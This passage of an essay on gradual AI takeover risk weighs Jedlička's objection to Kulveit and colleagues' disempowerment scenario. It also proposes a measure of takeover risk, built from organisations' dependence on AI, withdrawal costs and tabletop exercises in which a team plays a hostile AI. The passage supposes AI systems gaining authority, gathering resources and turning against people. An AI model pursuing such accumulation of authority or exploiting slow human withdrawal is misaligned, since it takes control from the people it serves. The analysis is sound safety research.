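Jedlička (2026) develops the second objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds the process up and leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed. Societies reflect on what is happening to them, so a steady slide without serious opposition would be historically odd. What people believe about AI can also matter as much as what it does. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe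 a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money.

That is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not manage it. The disagreement is over how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but they are presented as illustrations, without a claim that AI will follow any of them.

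As in a bank run, people could suddenly lose trust in AI systems that ran payments, hospitals and food deliveries, and a mass withdrawal could do great harm even if the systems had done nothing wrong. Neither side dwells on this danger. Making withdrawal less disruptive would make it safer to act on a suspicion, including a mistaken one.

In both accounts, the outcome depends on whether dependence grows faster than resistance, and organisations could start recording their dependence now. If the insurer's staff could do 40% of the approval work without the software this year but only 3% in three years, dependence is outpacing resistance there, whatever its directors think of AI.

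### What a measure of takeover risk would need

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) links AI integration to loss of control in words and a flowchart. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems, and growing out of their deep integration into society. In its flowchart, more capable AI leads to wider use, which displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities. The flowchart gives the order of events. To estimate the probability of losing control at each integration grade, a regulator would also need to know how much more likely each step becomes as the grade rises.

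Turning it into a measure would require at least the following:

- *A common unit.* Organisations would have to report the share of decisions under machine authority by the same rule, or an insurer that counted money could not be compared with a hospital that counted patients.
- *Who is behind each stream.* A hundred companies that use one model might be facing a single opponent with a hundred footholds. A hundred companies with unrelated systems would be in that position only if the systems cooperated.
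- *Withdrawal.* The measure would need the time and cost of taking each stream back, preferably from a drill.
- *What the authority is good for.* Control of a power grid is worth more in a conflict than control of the same amount of money in small loans.
- *Capability.* The better a system is at gathering resources for itself, the less its starting position adds.
- *The chance that it turns against people.* Integration grades contain almost no information about this.

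Checking the answer would be the hardest part, because no AI system has ever taken over a country. A measure could at best be tested on smaller events that resemble parts of a takeover. When a widely used AI service fails for a day, researchers could see whether companies with high withdrawal costs suffer most. Organisations could also hold exercises in which one team plays the hostile system, using only the permissions on the record sheets, and another plays the staff who begin to suspect it.

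Such exercises could show that one arrangement is more dangerous than another. Suppose the team playing the system does more damage when it controls a fifth of a company's decisions and staff need six weeks to take them back than when it controls two thirds and staff need an hour. A measure that counted only machine authority would wrongly rank the second arrangement as more dangerous. The exercises would still not produce a probability, because the human players can only try moves that people think of.
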